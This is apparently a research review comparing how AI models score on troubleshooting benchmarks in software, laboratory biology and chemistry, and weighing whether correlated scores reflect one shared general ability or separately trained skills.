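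Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that the models differ in overall level and not in profile, meaning that a better model tends to be better in every area of laboratory biology. The scores of four of the nine models, in percent, illustrate this for the six areas with more than a handful of tasks:

| Area (number of tasks) | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
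| Proteins (32) | 58.1 | 43.0 | 41.6 | 31.8 |
| Cell culture (27) | 58.4 | 46.5 | 46.7 | 32.8 |
| Molecular biology (26) | 64.0 | 51.0 | 49.6 | 39.9 |
| Staining and imaging (24) | 58.9 | 50.8 | 43.0 | 34.6 |
| Genomics (19) | 56.1 | 43.8 | 47.0 | 34.2 |
| Microbiology (14) | 58.3 | 47.9 | 46.3 | 31.0 |

Claude Opus 5 scores highest in every row, and all nine models do best in molecular biology. The models may have different strengths, since GPT-5.6 Sol beats Kimi K3 by almost 8 points in staining but trails it by about 3 in genomics. Each area has so few tasks that most of the confidence intervals extend 5 points or more either way, so the benchmark could easily miss moderate differences. The results are consistent with a troubleshooting skill shared across areas of biology, but they could also mean that the better models know more about every kind of laboratory work. They don't show whether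 the models would rank in the same order in software or chemistry.

### Chemistry: little public testing

Public benchmarks cover failed syntheses much less well. *TSBench* (Xu and Zhu, 2026) reviews existing chemistry benchmarks and mentions tests of facts, calculations, multi-step reasoning, chemical images and error correction, but none built from syntheses that failed at the bench. The review focuses on how reactions happen, so it may have missed such a benchmark. The UK AI Security Institute has chemistry troubleshooting questions but keeps them private. BenchBench-Protocol includes only one task on chemical synthesis. All nine models scored below their own averages on it, but one task is far too few to show a weakness in chemistry.

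Crucible, the set of planning and prediction tasks from Liu and colleagues, covers some of the knowledge a chemist would need to explain a low yield. TSBench's procedure is closer to troubleshooting, because the model sees why an attempt failed and can try again. Its subject is the transition state, the arrangement of atoms at the highest-energy point on the path from starting materials to products.

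The model receives the starting materials and products of a reaction and proposes a three-dimensional structure for the transition state, the highest-energy point on the path between them. A quantum-chemistry program adjusts the structure, checks that it is a transition state, and follows the path to lower energy in both directions. The attempt succeeds only if one direction leads to the right starting materials and the other to the right products. If every structure proposed in a round fails, the model uses the results of the calculations to diagnose the problem. It can then adjust the structure or abandon the reaction mechanism it proposed.

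For one reaction, all six first guesses failed in a similar way, with the new carbon-carbon bond breaking during the calculation. The model rejected its mechanism as wrong and proposed two others instead of continuing to adjust the bond length. A guess based on each new mechanism passed.

Seven models each attempted 78 reactions, for a total of 546 attempts. The success rate was 50.4% after the first round, 61.7% after one revision and 66.8% after two. In 72.4% of the attempts that never succeeded, the final round mostly produced paths that led to the wrong substances. The models could often build something that looked like a transition state but belonged to a different reaction.

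The rise of 16.4 percentage points may not be due to diagnosis alone, because the revisions also gave the models more guesses. On BenchBench-Protocol, taking the best of ten independent answers raised scores by 10 to 18 points with no feedback. To separate the two effects in TSBench, some models would have to make the extra guesses without seeing why the earlier ones failed. Xu and Zhu also report that 83.5% of the later successes with a classifiable diagnosis followed advice to replace the mechanism. But 80.0% of all classifiable diagnoses included that advice, so the share among successes is only slightly higher than expected if the advice made no difference.

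TSBench also leaves out most of what goes wrong in a laboratory. Its calculations include no solvent, wet reagents, impurities or losses during purification. A model could do very well on it and still be unable to explain why a student's ester synthesis gave a 40% yield. In some ways the task is more like debugging than laboratory work, since a computer runs each attempt and returns a detailed record of the failure.

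### Why the scores are hard to compare

The main public tests differ in what the model can do before it gives a final answer and in who or what grades that answer.

| Test | What the model can do first | How it is graded | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Edit and run the program | Hidden tests | A developer solved every problem |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | Edit and run the program | Hidden tests and a maintainer's criteria | Maintainers set the standard |
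| ProtocolQA, short-answer | Read, and search the web in some runs | Match with the correct repair | Median expert 42% |
| BioLP-bench | Read the protocol | Another model | Graduate students about 38% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Read and look at images | Answer key | Average expert 22.1% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Read the protocol and the result | Match with the expert's answer | 80th-percentile expert 36.4% |
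| BenchBench-Protocol | Read and search the web | Another model, with weighted criteria | None |
| TSBench | Build structures and revise them after failures | Quantum-chemistry calculations | None |

For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini with a tool for repeatedly editing and debugging files. The models could not see the hidden tests, but they could run the program and notice when a repair had not worked. A model answering a ProtocolQA question cannot run a control or look at a second gel. If it scores higher in software, the test format may be the reason, rather than a difference in its knowledge of the two domains.

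The blank gel from the earlier example shows how large this effect could be. The first student's priors were 0.5 for a spoiled ingredient, 0.3 for a temperature that was too high and 0.2 for damaged DNA. If the student has to answer immediately, the best choice is the spoiled ingredient, which is right 50% of the time. Suppose the student can run the control first. If it is blank, the best answer is still the spoiled ingredient. If it shows a band, the best answer becomes the temperature. The probability of a correct answer is then

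0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.69.

One control raises the expected score by 19 percentage points, even though the student knows no more biology and reasons no better. A single written answer also leaves out an important part of troubleshooting, which is choosing a test and revising the list of faults after seeing the result. Being very good at this would do little to raise a model's score on most of the biology benchmarks.

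Researchers can already change part of the test format while keeping the questions the same. Inspect Evals' *LABBench2*, a public listing of the test software, describes running the biology tasks with the model alone, with tools, or with an agent in an isolated computer environment. Comparing the results could show how much searching and calculating help. The feedback would still be poorer than in software troubleshooting, because no computer environment can run a new PCR.

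### A study with matched tests

To find out how much of a gap comes from the domain, researchers would need tests that match in every other respect. They could begin with the same kinds of fault in ordinary programs and teaching-laboratory experiments, for example:

| Kind of fault | Software | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | A count is one too high | The temperature is too high for the primers | There is too little acid for a good yield |
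| Missing part | The program never loads its data | The tube contains no enzyme | The flask contains no catalyst |
| Bad input | A data file has errors in it | The DNA has broken down | The acid contains water |
| Misleading measurement | The display cuts off the last number | The student forgot to stain the gel | The balance reads too low |

Each model would attempt every problem in two formats. In the written format, it would read a description and give one answer, even in software, and the descriptions would be of similar length in each domain. In the interactive format, it could request the results of, say, five tests before answering. A computer could run the software tests on demand. For the laboratory problems, researchers would run the experiments beforehand and store the results. An experiment with six possible faults and eight tests would need 48 results, or 144 if the researchers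 ran each combination three times to capture chance variation. This would be a lot of work, but PCR and ester synthesis are cheap and safe enough to make it practical.

Graders should score diagnosis and repair separately. *LabCompiler* (2026) does this for biology by scoring whether a model identifies the type of error and how well it corrects the protocol. The same graders could apply the same criteria in all three domains, without giving marks for programming style. New, unpublished problems would reduce the risk that models had already seen the answers.

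Difficulty is the hardest thing to match across the three domains. Specialists in each domain could attempt the problems with the same time limit and number of tests, and researchers could then choose sets on which the three groups did equally well. That would match difficulty for people, but a question that most biologists get wrong may be easy for a model that was trained on the relevant paper. Researchers should therefore also compare how the models rank in each domain, which depends less on the overall difficulty of each set. They would need at least two separate sets of problems per domain to learn how much the rankings vary within a domain.

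Suppose models average 70% on interactive debugging and 40% on written biology problems. If they score 45% on written debugging problems, format accounts for 25 points of the 30-point gap, leaving 5 for the domain. If they score 65%, format accounts for only 5 points. The interactive biology score would then show whether models use experimental results as well as they use a program's output. Giving some models a sheet of relevant facts, as Lee and Pennington did with their human participants, would help show whether any remaining gap comes from missing knowledge.

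## Do scores in the three domains rise together?

If troubleshooting depends mostly on a shared capability, a model that beats another at debugging should usually also beat it at diagnosing blank gels and low yields. A rise in scores across all three domains since 2023 is weaker evidence of a shared capability, because later models tend to be better at most things and scores on almost every benchmark have risen. Better tests are whether the same models score highest in each domain, and whether a model that gains a lot in one also gains a lot in the others.

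### Biology and chemistry

The UK AI Security Institute has made the closest comparison between two of the domains. It wrote open-ended questions about common laboratory problems in biology and chemistry, and uses language models to grade the answers. Because the two sets of questions have the same format, their scores are much easier to compare than scores on tests like SWE-bench Verified and ProtocolQA.

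In mid-2024, the Institute tested the first model that outscored its human experts at troubleshooting. By late 2025, every leading model it tested outscored them, and the best scored almost 90% higher. The Institute gives this figure beside the biology baseline of 44%, which implies that the best models earned a little over 80% of the marks. The same margin over the chemistry baseline of 38% would mean a score of about 72%. The same relative lead over the experts can therefore mean scores more than 10 points apart in the two subjects.

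The troubleshooting questions belong to two larger sets, each with more than 280 questions on experimental design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. On the biology set, models overtook the human experts at the start of 2024, and by 2025 the best scored about 60% above them. Model scores in chemistry lagged but were catching up quickly. Some of this lag may come from the human scores, because the experts averaged 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. A model that scored 45% on both would be above the biologists' average but below the chemists'.

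The Institute's charts mostly show the best score that any model had reached by each date. These lines can never fall, so two of them will seem to rise together even when the underlying abilities are unrelated. If developers released a model every six months, and each one set a new record in either biology or chemistry but never in both, both lines would climb over a few years even though no model had improved in the two subjects at once.

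The type of question also affects when models overtake people. The Institute's separate set of troubleshooting questions with images, such as photographs of bacterial colonies or glassware, is based on problems a beginner would meet when following a protocol. Models first beat the experts on these in mid-2025, a year later than on the written questions. A year's delay between a software test and a biology test could therefore be due more to images than to biology.

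Software scores also depend on the program that lets a model edit files and run code. In late 2024, the best such programs raised the average success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40% over a basic one. A gain like that would make software appear to pull ahead of the laboratory domains even if the models had not changed.

### Software and biology

OpenAI tests its main models on both debugging and biology troubleshooting, and publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The debugging test consists of 41 bugs that arose in OpenAI's research experiments and took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It tests troubleshooting more directly than most coding benchmarks, because the model has to search a large amount of code and experimental data for the cause of a failure.

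OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model's biology results only relative to other scores. OpenAI then reported a median debugging score of 50.5% for GPT-5.5, not significantly better than GPT-5.4's. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the later GPT-6 card, which covers three models, give more of the biology scores as numbers. The figures in brackets count every refusal as a correct answer.

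| Model | Research debugging | ProtocolQA, short-answer | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Close to GPT-5.5 | Below 54% | Slightly above earlier models |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | Below 54% | Above 48.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Clearly above GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.0% | 41.4% (45.4%) | 48.4% (63.5%) |
| GPT-6 Sol | Slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 45.3% |
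| GPT-6 Luna | Slightly below GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.9% | 38.6% |

Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the debugging score rose by more than half. On problems that require working out what an unfamiliar program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 99.2% when given four attempts at each, against 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The biology scores barely changed. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on TroubleshootingBench, a drop that OpenAI thinks could be noise. Before adjustment for refusals, Astra scored less than half a point above GPT-5.6 Sol on that test and about two points below it on ProtocolQA.

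Refusals make the comparison less clear. OpenAI trains its models to decline some biology questions, and Astra declined more of them on some tests than earlier models had. Counting every refusal as correct gives an upper bound. A more realistic estimate leaves out the refused questions. If s is the ordinary score and u is the upper bound, the model refused a share u − s of the questions, and its score on the rest was

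s / (1 − (u − s)).

On TroubleshootingBench this gives 0.484 / 0.85, or about 57%, and on ProtocolQA it gives about 43%. So Astra may have improved by several points on TroubleshootingBench, but there is no sign of a gain on ProtocolQA. The estimate assumes that the refused questions were about as hard as the others, which may be wrong. It is also unclear how much the other models' refusals lowered their scores.

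Another possible explanation is that the biology tests can no longer distinguish between good models. OpenAI says that TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation, the point at which better models stop getting higher scores. Justen (2025), in *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between late 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks. The best score on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test more than quadrupled over that period, but scores on some of the older benchmarks levelled off well below 100%, possibly because some of the questions or answers contained errors. The same may be happening on TroubleshootingBench, where the best models get about half the questions right. If so, its flat scores are weak evidence about whether troubleshooting in biology has kept up with debugging.

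Results from other biology tests are mixed. SecureBio also tested Astra before its release and excluded refused questions from the scores. According to OpenAI, Astra set a record of 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test. It scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of knowledge about human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%) and worse on a third expert-level test, World-Class Bio (61.6% against 67.6%). Astra's large gain in debugging therefore came with a gain on only one of the three biology tests. If the two domains share a capability, its effect on biology scores was too small or too uneven to show up consistently.

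### A rank correlation from four models

The cards give enough information to rank four models on all three tests. In debugging, GPT-6 Astra comes first, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and probably GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Luna's place is an inference, because OpenAI says only that it scored slightly below GPT-5.6 Luna, which was not among the models that clearly improved on GPT-5.5.

Rank correlation measures how well two such orders agree. For each model, take the difference d between its positions on the two tests. With n models and no ties, the correlation is

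ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)).

It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. TroubleshootingBench puts the four models in the same order as debugging does, so the correlation is 1. ProtocolQA puts GPT-6 Sol first, then GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra and Luna. Astra and GPT-6 Sol have each moved by two places, so the sum of d² is 8, and

ρ = 1 − (6 × 8) / 60 = 0.2.

The two biology tests also correlate at only 0.2 with each other, so ProtocolQA's low correlation with debugging is poor evidence of a divide between software and biology.

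These correlations are also fragile. Counting Astra's refusals on ProtocolQA as correct would move it into first place and raise the correlation with debugging from 0.2 to 0.8. Leaving out Luna, which belongs to OpenAI's cheapest line of models, would lower the correlation from 0.2 to −1, because the other three models rank in opposite order on the two tests. These three are only about three questions apart out of 108 on ProtocolQA. On TroubleshootingBench, Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by less than one question out of 156. Rerunning the tests could easily change either order.

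Four models can be ranked in 24 different orders. Even if two tests were unrelated, they would rank the models identically in one of those 24 cases and have a correlation of 0.2 or more in 11 of them. The sample would need to be much larger to estimate the correlation precisely. If a study of 20 unrelated models found a correlation of 0.68, the true value could plausibly range from about 0.3 to 0.9. With 100 models, the range would narrow to roughly 0.56 to 0.77. Models from the same developer also share training data and methods, so six OpenAI models provide less information than six models from different companies would.

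Chemistry is missing from this comparison. OpenAI concentrates on biology because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and the cards include no test of troubleshooting failed syntheses. The closest test is a biochemistry knowledge test that OpenAI gave to GPT-5.5, which includes predicting the products of reactions and tracing how electrons move during them. GPT-5.5 scored 32.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 31.0%. Debugging scores also changed little between these two models. Two small changes are weak evidence of a connection, and explaining why a reaction failed takes more than knowing what it should produce.

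The system cards cover troubleshooting in software and biology, while the UK AI Security Institute covers it in biology and chemistry. The Institute also tests models on software tasks, but it reports general trends and deliberately does not compare particular models. Neither source gives a correlation of troubleshooting scores across all three domains.

### Debugging and other software skills

Researchers often use general coding benchmarks to stand in for debugging, which is reasonable only if models that do well at one also do well at the other. OpenAI's tests give some reason to doubt that they do. In Monorepo-Bench, a model makes a requested change to a large codebase, and hidden tests determine whether it succeeded. In OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a model must find the causes of 20 problems, such as subtle bugs or unexplained drops in performance, that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at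 least a day. The model can look through the code and the records of the original experiments.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.4 did slightly better than the comparison models on Monorepo-Bench and much better on a set of machine-learning competitions, but the older GPT-5.2-Codex had the highest score on the diagnosis problems, 8.3%. In OpenAI's tests of the next model, GPT-5.5 was ahead on Monorepo-Bench and the competitions, but GPT-5.3-Codex did best on the diagnosis problems, with 5.8%. Judging by these results, newer models became better at writing code without becoming better at the hardest diagnoses.

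But the test has only 20 problems, so each is worth 5 percentage points, and these scores correspond to between one and two solved problems. OpenAI later dropped the test after finding that models could not have solved some of the problems under the test conditions. A lead of half a problem on such a test is very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

Scores on the 41 research bugs are a better guide, and they mostly rise and fall with scores on other software skills. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra improved on GPT-5.5 both at debugging and at speeding up the training of a small language model. GPT-6 Astra improved further on both tasks. GPT-6 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at debugging and at writing kernels, the small, fast programs that run on AI chips. This shared drop is more informative than another case of a newer model doing better at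 everything.

Difficulty may matter more than whether the task is writing or repairing code. When OpenAI grouped the research bugs by roughly how long each would have taken an experienced researcher, GPT-5.5 was less reliable on the longer ones. An answer passed if it would have helped the researcher get unstuck, even if it only partly explained the cause. A model that scores well on short bugs could still be weak at the long investigations that a failed experiment often requires.

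### The wider pattern across benchmarks

Studies of many models and many kinds of test give steadier results, although they seldom concern troubleshooting. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. If scores follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of 0.68 means that when two models are compared, the one that scores higher on one benchmark also scores higher on the other about 75% of the time. The figure is about 80% for a correlation of 0.79 and would be 50% for unrelated benchmarks.

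So if one model beats another on a test in one category, that result predicts which model will do better in a different category nearly as well as it predicts which will do better on a second test in the same category. Even two tests of the same skill rarely agree perfectly, because each has a limited number of questions and its own peculiarities. If 0.79 is about the best agreement one can expect, the correlation between the underlying skills in different categories is closer to 0.68 / 0.79, or 0.86. This correction is rough, since benchmarks in one category may measure different skills too. It also doesn't remove the effect of release date, which raises correlations both within and between categories.

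Factor analysis looks for a small number of dimensions that account for most of the variation in a table of scores. Several analyses from 2026 find one dominant dimension, or general factor, and in one of them, which covers 156 models, it accounts for 75% of the variation. This may sound like separate confirmation of Epoch AI's result, but it is largely the same fact in another form. If k benchmarks all have a correlation of r with one another, the largest factor accounts for a share

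(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

of the variation. Ten benchmarks with correlations of 0.68 would give 71%. Any set of tests on which the same models tend to do well will produce a large general factor, whatever the reason they do well.

Some pairs of tests don't fit the general pattern. Krakauer reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a hard knowledge test, which is close to what unrelated tests would give. Low correlations can arise when a study compares only models of similar quality, because their general ability varies little. For example, if the models' scores on one test had only a quarter of their usual spread, a correlation of 0.68 would shrink to about 0.23. That is still well above 0.04, so an unusually narrow group of models probably wouldn't explain Krakauer's result unless chance or a real difference between the skills also contributed. A real difference would matter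 for laboratory troubleshooting, which requires a good deal of specialised knowledge as well as reasoning.

An October 2026 study of many tasks likewise finds that models rank in a different order in some subjects than in the rest. Averages can hide such subjects. Suppose nine of ten benchmarks have correlations of 0.8 with one another, while the tenth, a test of failed syntheses, has no correlation with any of them. The median correlation would be 0.8 and the general factor would account for 74% of the variation, almost the same share as in the analysis of 156 models. But a model's scores on the other nine would not help predict its score on the test of failed syntheses.

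## Does correlation show one shared ability?

When the same models do well in different fields, it is natural to suppose that one ability is behind all their scores. That conclusion depends on four premises:

- Models that score higher in one domain also tend to score higher in the others.
- They do so for some reason besides newer and larger models being better at everything.
- The agreement that remains comes from one ability, and not from several that developers improve at the same time.
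- The models and benchmarks in the sample are typical enough for the result to apply to troubleshooting.

Scores on general benchmarks agree across categories, with a median correlation of 0.68 in Epoch AI's data. There is much less evidence on troubleshooting, because only a handful of OpenAI models have published scores in both software and biology. The other premises are harder to check.

### Newer models are better at everything

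A developer that releases a model in 2026 usually has more computing power and data than it had in 2024, and has paid for more training aimed at software, biology and chemistry. The new model would probably beat its 2024 model in all three domains even if the skills were unrelated. Similarly, taller children in a primary school tend to know more words because height and vocabulary both grow with age. Among children of the same age, height would hardly predict vocabulary.

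Partial correlation makes this kind of same-age comparison for models. It is the correlation between two measures after removing the part of each that a third measure predicts. For tests x and y and release date t, it is

r(xy, adjusted for t) = (r_xy − r_xt × r_yt) / √((1 − r_xt²)(1 − r_yt²)).

The numerator subtracts the correlation that release date alone would produce, and the denominator adjusts for the smaller variation left in each test's scores after removing the effect of release date.

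As an illustration, suppose two tests correlate at 0.79 and each has a squared correlation of 0.505 with release date, so that date accounts for about half the variation in each. If date were their only link, the tests would correlate at 0.505. The adjusted correlation is

(0.79 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.58.

After adjusting for date, the correlation is 0.58, which means that if one model scores higher than another on one test, it also scores higher on the other test about 70% of the time, compared with about 80% before the adjustment. The adjusted correlation would fall to zero only if date accounted for 79% of the variation in scores on each test.

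Release date doesn't itself affect scores, so adjusting for it can remove too much or too little of the correlation between them. If developers have spent three years improving one general ability, that ability rises with release date, and the adjustment removes much of what the researcher wants to find. The adjustment can remove too little when models of the same age differ in size and cost. OpenAI described GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra in the same system card, but Luna scored lower in debugging and on both biology tests. Adjusting for date would leave that consistent gap in place, and a difference in size or training budget could explain it without any shared ability.

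### How much agreement survives

Three studies have made adjustments of this kind. None includes a test of laboratory troubleshooting, so they apply to it only by analogy.

| Study | Sample | Adjusted for | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | Model size | About 62% to 49% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Release date | 90% to 77% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | Release date | 74.5% to 59.6% |

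Zhu's percentages are shares of only the variation that the benchmarks have in common, while the other studies' percentages are shares of the total variation. Still, the largest factor's share falls by 12 to 15 percentage points in each study and remains large.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses a public leaderboard of open models, whose sizes are known. The 19 tasks are short puzzles, such as detecting sarcasm or keeping track of objects as people swap them. For each task, Kearns fitted a curve that predicts the score from the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores across tasks. The mean correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so model size explains some of the agreement, but far from all of it.

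Kearns goes further and calls the dominant factor an illusory stand-in for model size, but his results support this less well. In the simplest analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variation. In the analysis he prefers, which includes model size and rescales the scores, the largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But rescaling the scores without including size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the rescaling seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Kearns also warns that his data are observational and cannot establish what causes the scores.

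Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. After removing this trend, Krakauer found that all ten pairs of benchmarks were still positively correlated, with a mean correlation of 0.71. Scores for writing short programs correlated at 0.90 with scores for school arithmetic, and competition mathematics correlated at 0.86 with graduate-level science questions. The lowest correlation, between arithmetic and the science questions, was 0.47.

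Krakauer also sees signs of specialisation. After he removed the general factor, the remaining correlations between benchmarks averaged −0.24, and most were negative. But a negative average would appear whether or not models specialise. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. With k benchmarks, that forces the mean correlation to about −1 / (k − 1), which is −0.25 for five. So only the pattern among particular pairs of benchmarks can be informative.

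### Zhu's two tests

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied much more recent models. The data come from a leaderboard on which one company, Artificial Analysis, runs every benchmark itself. In July 2026 it listed 548 configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort. Zhu kept the 421 with enough scores on the twelve chosen benchmarks. The main results come from the 96 that had scores on all twelve.

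Four of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls economic benchmarks, imitate paid work such as handling banking requests or completing jobs in a computer terminal. The other eight cover areas such as science questions, scientific programming, physics problems and following instructions. Zhu set four hypotheses and their pass marks before looking at the data, and reports that two failed or partly failed.

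The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and every pair was positively correlated. To decide how many factors the scores support, Zhu compared them with random data of the same shape. The largest factor had an eigenvalue (a measure of how much variation it accounts for) of 9.53, while random data would seldom exceed 1.79. The second had an eigenvalue of 0.91, below the 1.57 that random data can produce, so this test supports only one factor. Zhu also extracted three factors to measure how dominant the largest was, and it accounted for 74.5% of the common variation. A curve based on release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on that factor (R² = 0.505).

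Adjusting every benchmark for date lowered the factor's share by 14.9 percentage points, just short of the 15 Zhu had set as the pass mark, so Zhu recorded a failure. The 95% interval matters more than the narrow miss, because it runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. When Zhu used one row per model instead of one per configuration, the fall was 24.1 points. In a subset of 58 models with known training compute, adjusting for date alone lowered the share by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. An extra adjustment would normally be expected to lower the share further, so the share is probably not very stable in samples this small. The more secure finding is that exactly one factor still passed the random-data comparison after date adjustment.

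Zhu then ran two tests of whether the economic benchmarks measure something distinct. The structural test checks whether they form a separate factor after adjusting for date. They did not, because the data supported only one factor. When Zhu extracted three anyway, the two terminal benchmarks fell mainly on one factor and the graduate-level science questions on another. This resembles the split between software work and scientific knowledge that we would expect if domain knowledge were separate. But scientific programming fell mainly on the same factor as the science questions, the factors were strongly correlated, and no rule justified extracting three, so the split needs to be tested again with more data.

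For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted models' scores on it from the other eleven. The average of those eleven scores accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Three factors accounted for 81%, reducing the mean squared error by 0.037 (interval 0.019 to 0.055) on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. Three factors also predicted seven of the eight other benchmarks better than the average did. So the scores contain some useful information that a single overall number leaves out.

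Both results can be right because the tests have different thresholds. A second factor has to explain a lot of the variation to stand out from random data, while a small but consistent improvement in prediction can be statistically clear. The improvement appeared with two forms of linear regression but reversed with two decision-tree methods, which fitted the data worse and may need more than 96 examples.

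If laboratory troubleshooting behaves like Zhu's economic benchmarks, a model's average score on other benchmarks should predict most of how it compares with other models in the laboratory. But Zhu hid only one of the four economic benchmarks at a time, leaving the other three among the predictors. Someone using software scores to predict how well a model troubleshoots failed syntheses would have no such closely related benchmarks, so the prediction would probably be worse.

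### Small and selected samples

These studies contain less independent evidence than their sample sizes suggest. The leaderboard that Kearns used covers thousands of models but only 64 distinct architectures, and models with the same architecture are likely to have similar strengths. The factor analysis of 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) agrees with Zhu's result, but the two are not fully independent because both use scores from Artificial Analysis.

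Krakauer found that the largest factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months and 64% among four models from after that. If this trend is real, correlations from older models overstate how closely skills now go together. But Krakauer treats the latest result as provisional, and even his full sample of 19 models is too small to estimate a correlation precisely.

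The choice of models can raise or lower the correlation between benchmarks. Epoch AI required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks, and notes that benchmarks with scores for models from many different years tend to correlate with each other. One benchmark in its collection covers models from 2019 to 2025, while another covers only models released since December 2024. Developers' decisions about which models to release can lower correlations. If a company trains many models but releases only those with a high average across code and biology, any released model that is weak in code must be strong in biology. The two skills will therefore look less related among the released models than among all the models the company trained.

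Benchmarks are selected too. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI suspects that people pay more attention to benchmarks on which the top models do badly. A collection of popular benchmarks may therefore give a distorted picture of which tasks are hard for models.

### "Deep" and "contingent" worlds

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could explain the agreement. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and improving each one takes unrelated work, but developers pay for all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

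A simple calculation explains why the scores look alike in both. In a deep world, let a model's score on each test be its general ability plus an independent error. If ability varies between models with variance A and the errors have variance E, any two tests correlate at

A / (A + E).

In a contingent world, the score depends only on how much the developer spent on that skill. Some developers have larger budgets than others, and each slightly favours some skills. If A is now the variance in overall budgets and E the variance in those preferences, the formula is the same. A correlation of 0.79 means that A is about 3.8 times E, but a researcher with only the table of scores can't tell whether A is the variance in ability or in budgets.

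A possibility between the two is that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small skills, an old argument in psychology that Krakauer credits to Godfrey Thomson. Suppose there are 100 independent skills and each test depends equally on 70 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share 49 on average, giving a correlation of 49/70, or 0.7, without any general ability. Debugging and diagnosing a blank gel could overlap like this, since both require careful reading and keeping track of several possible causes. An improvement in debugging would then carry over to diagnosing gels only if it came from a skill that both use.

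Epoch AI used principal-component analysis to look for separate skills. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. The first component captured about half the variation and gave similar positive weights to benchmarks as different as science questions and software repair. The second was only borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at long tasks on computers but relatively weak at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models from Anthropic and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness".

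Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the software advantage was still present in May 2026, while the gap in mathematics may have been narrowing. Such narrowing would fit either world, because Anthropic may have begun to train its models for mathematics, or its other training may have started to carry over. These domain scores cannot show whether software is improving faster than mathematics, because the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*.

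### The case for each

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a version of the case for the deep world in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. His main example is pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly to other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could do things nobody had taught it, such as roughly extending the trend in a list of house sizes and prices. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to go the same way as developers extend it from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. On this view, developers build a wide range of training tasks so that models generalise, and they do not need a task for every skill.

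Amodei says that training on tasks with checkable answers already improves models at tasks without them. That would matter a lot for biology and chemistry, where checking a diagnosis can take days. But he is less certain about tasks that are hard to verify, such as scientific discovery. Supporters of the idea of one shared ability can add that researchers still find a general factor after every adjustment for date or size they have tried.

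*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, argues the opposite. Developers are trying to "bake in" skills, and a supply chain of companies builds practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. People do not need a course for each program they use at work. If models could learn as generally as people do, it is hard to see why developers would pay for so much practice. By the same reasoning, a model might need separate practice in diagnosing failed syntheses, even if it was very good at debugging software.

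A developer would buy many kinds of practice either to teach each skill or to produce generalisation, so the spending is consistent with both views. The views differ on what happens to skills that developers leave out.

### Observations that could separate them

To find out, Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual benchmark that they have not seen and developers have had no reason to train for, then checking whether scores follow the general factor. In a deep world they should, while in a contingent world the leading models should have little advantage. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

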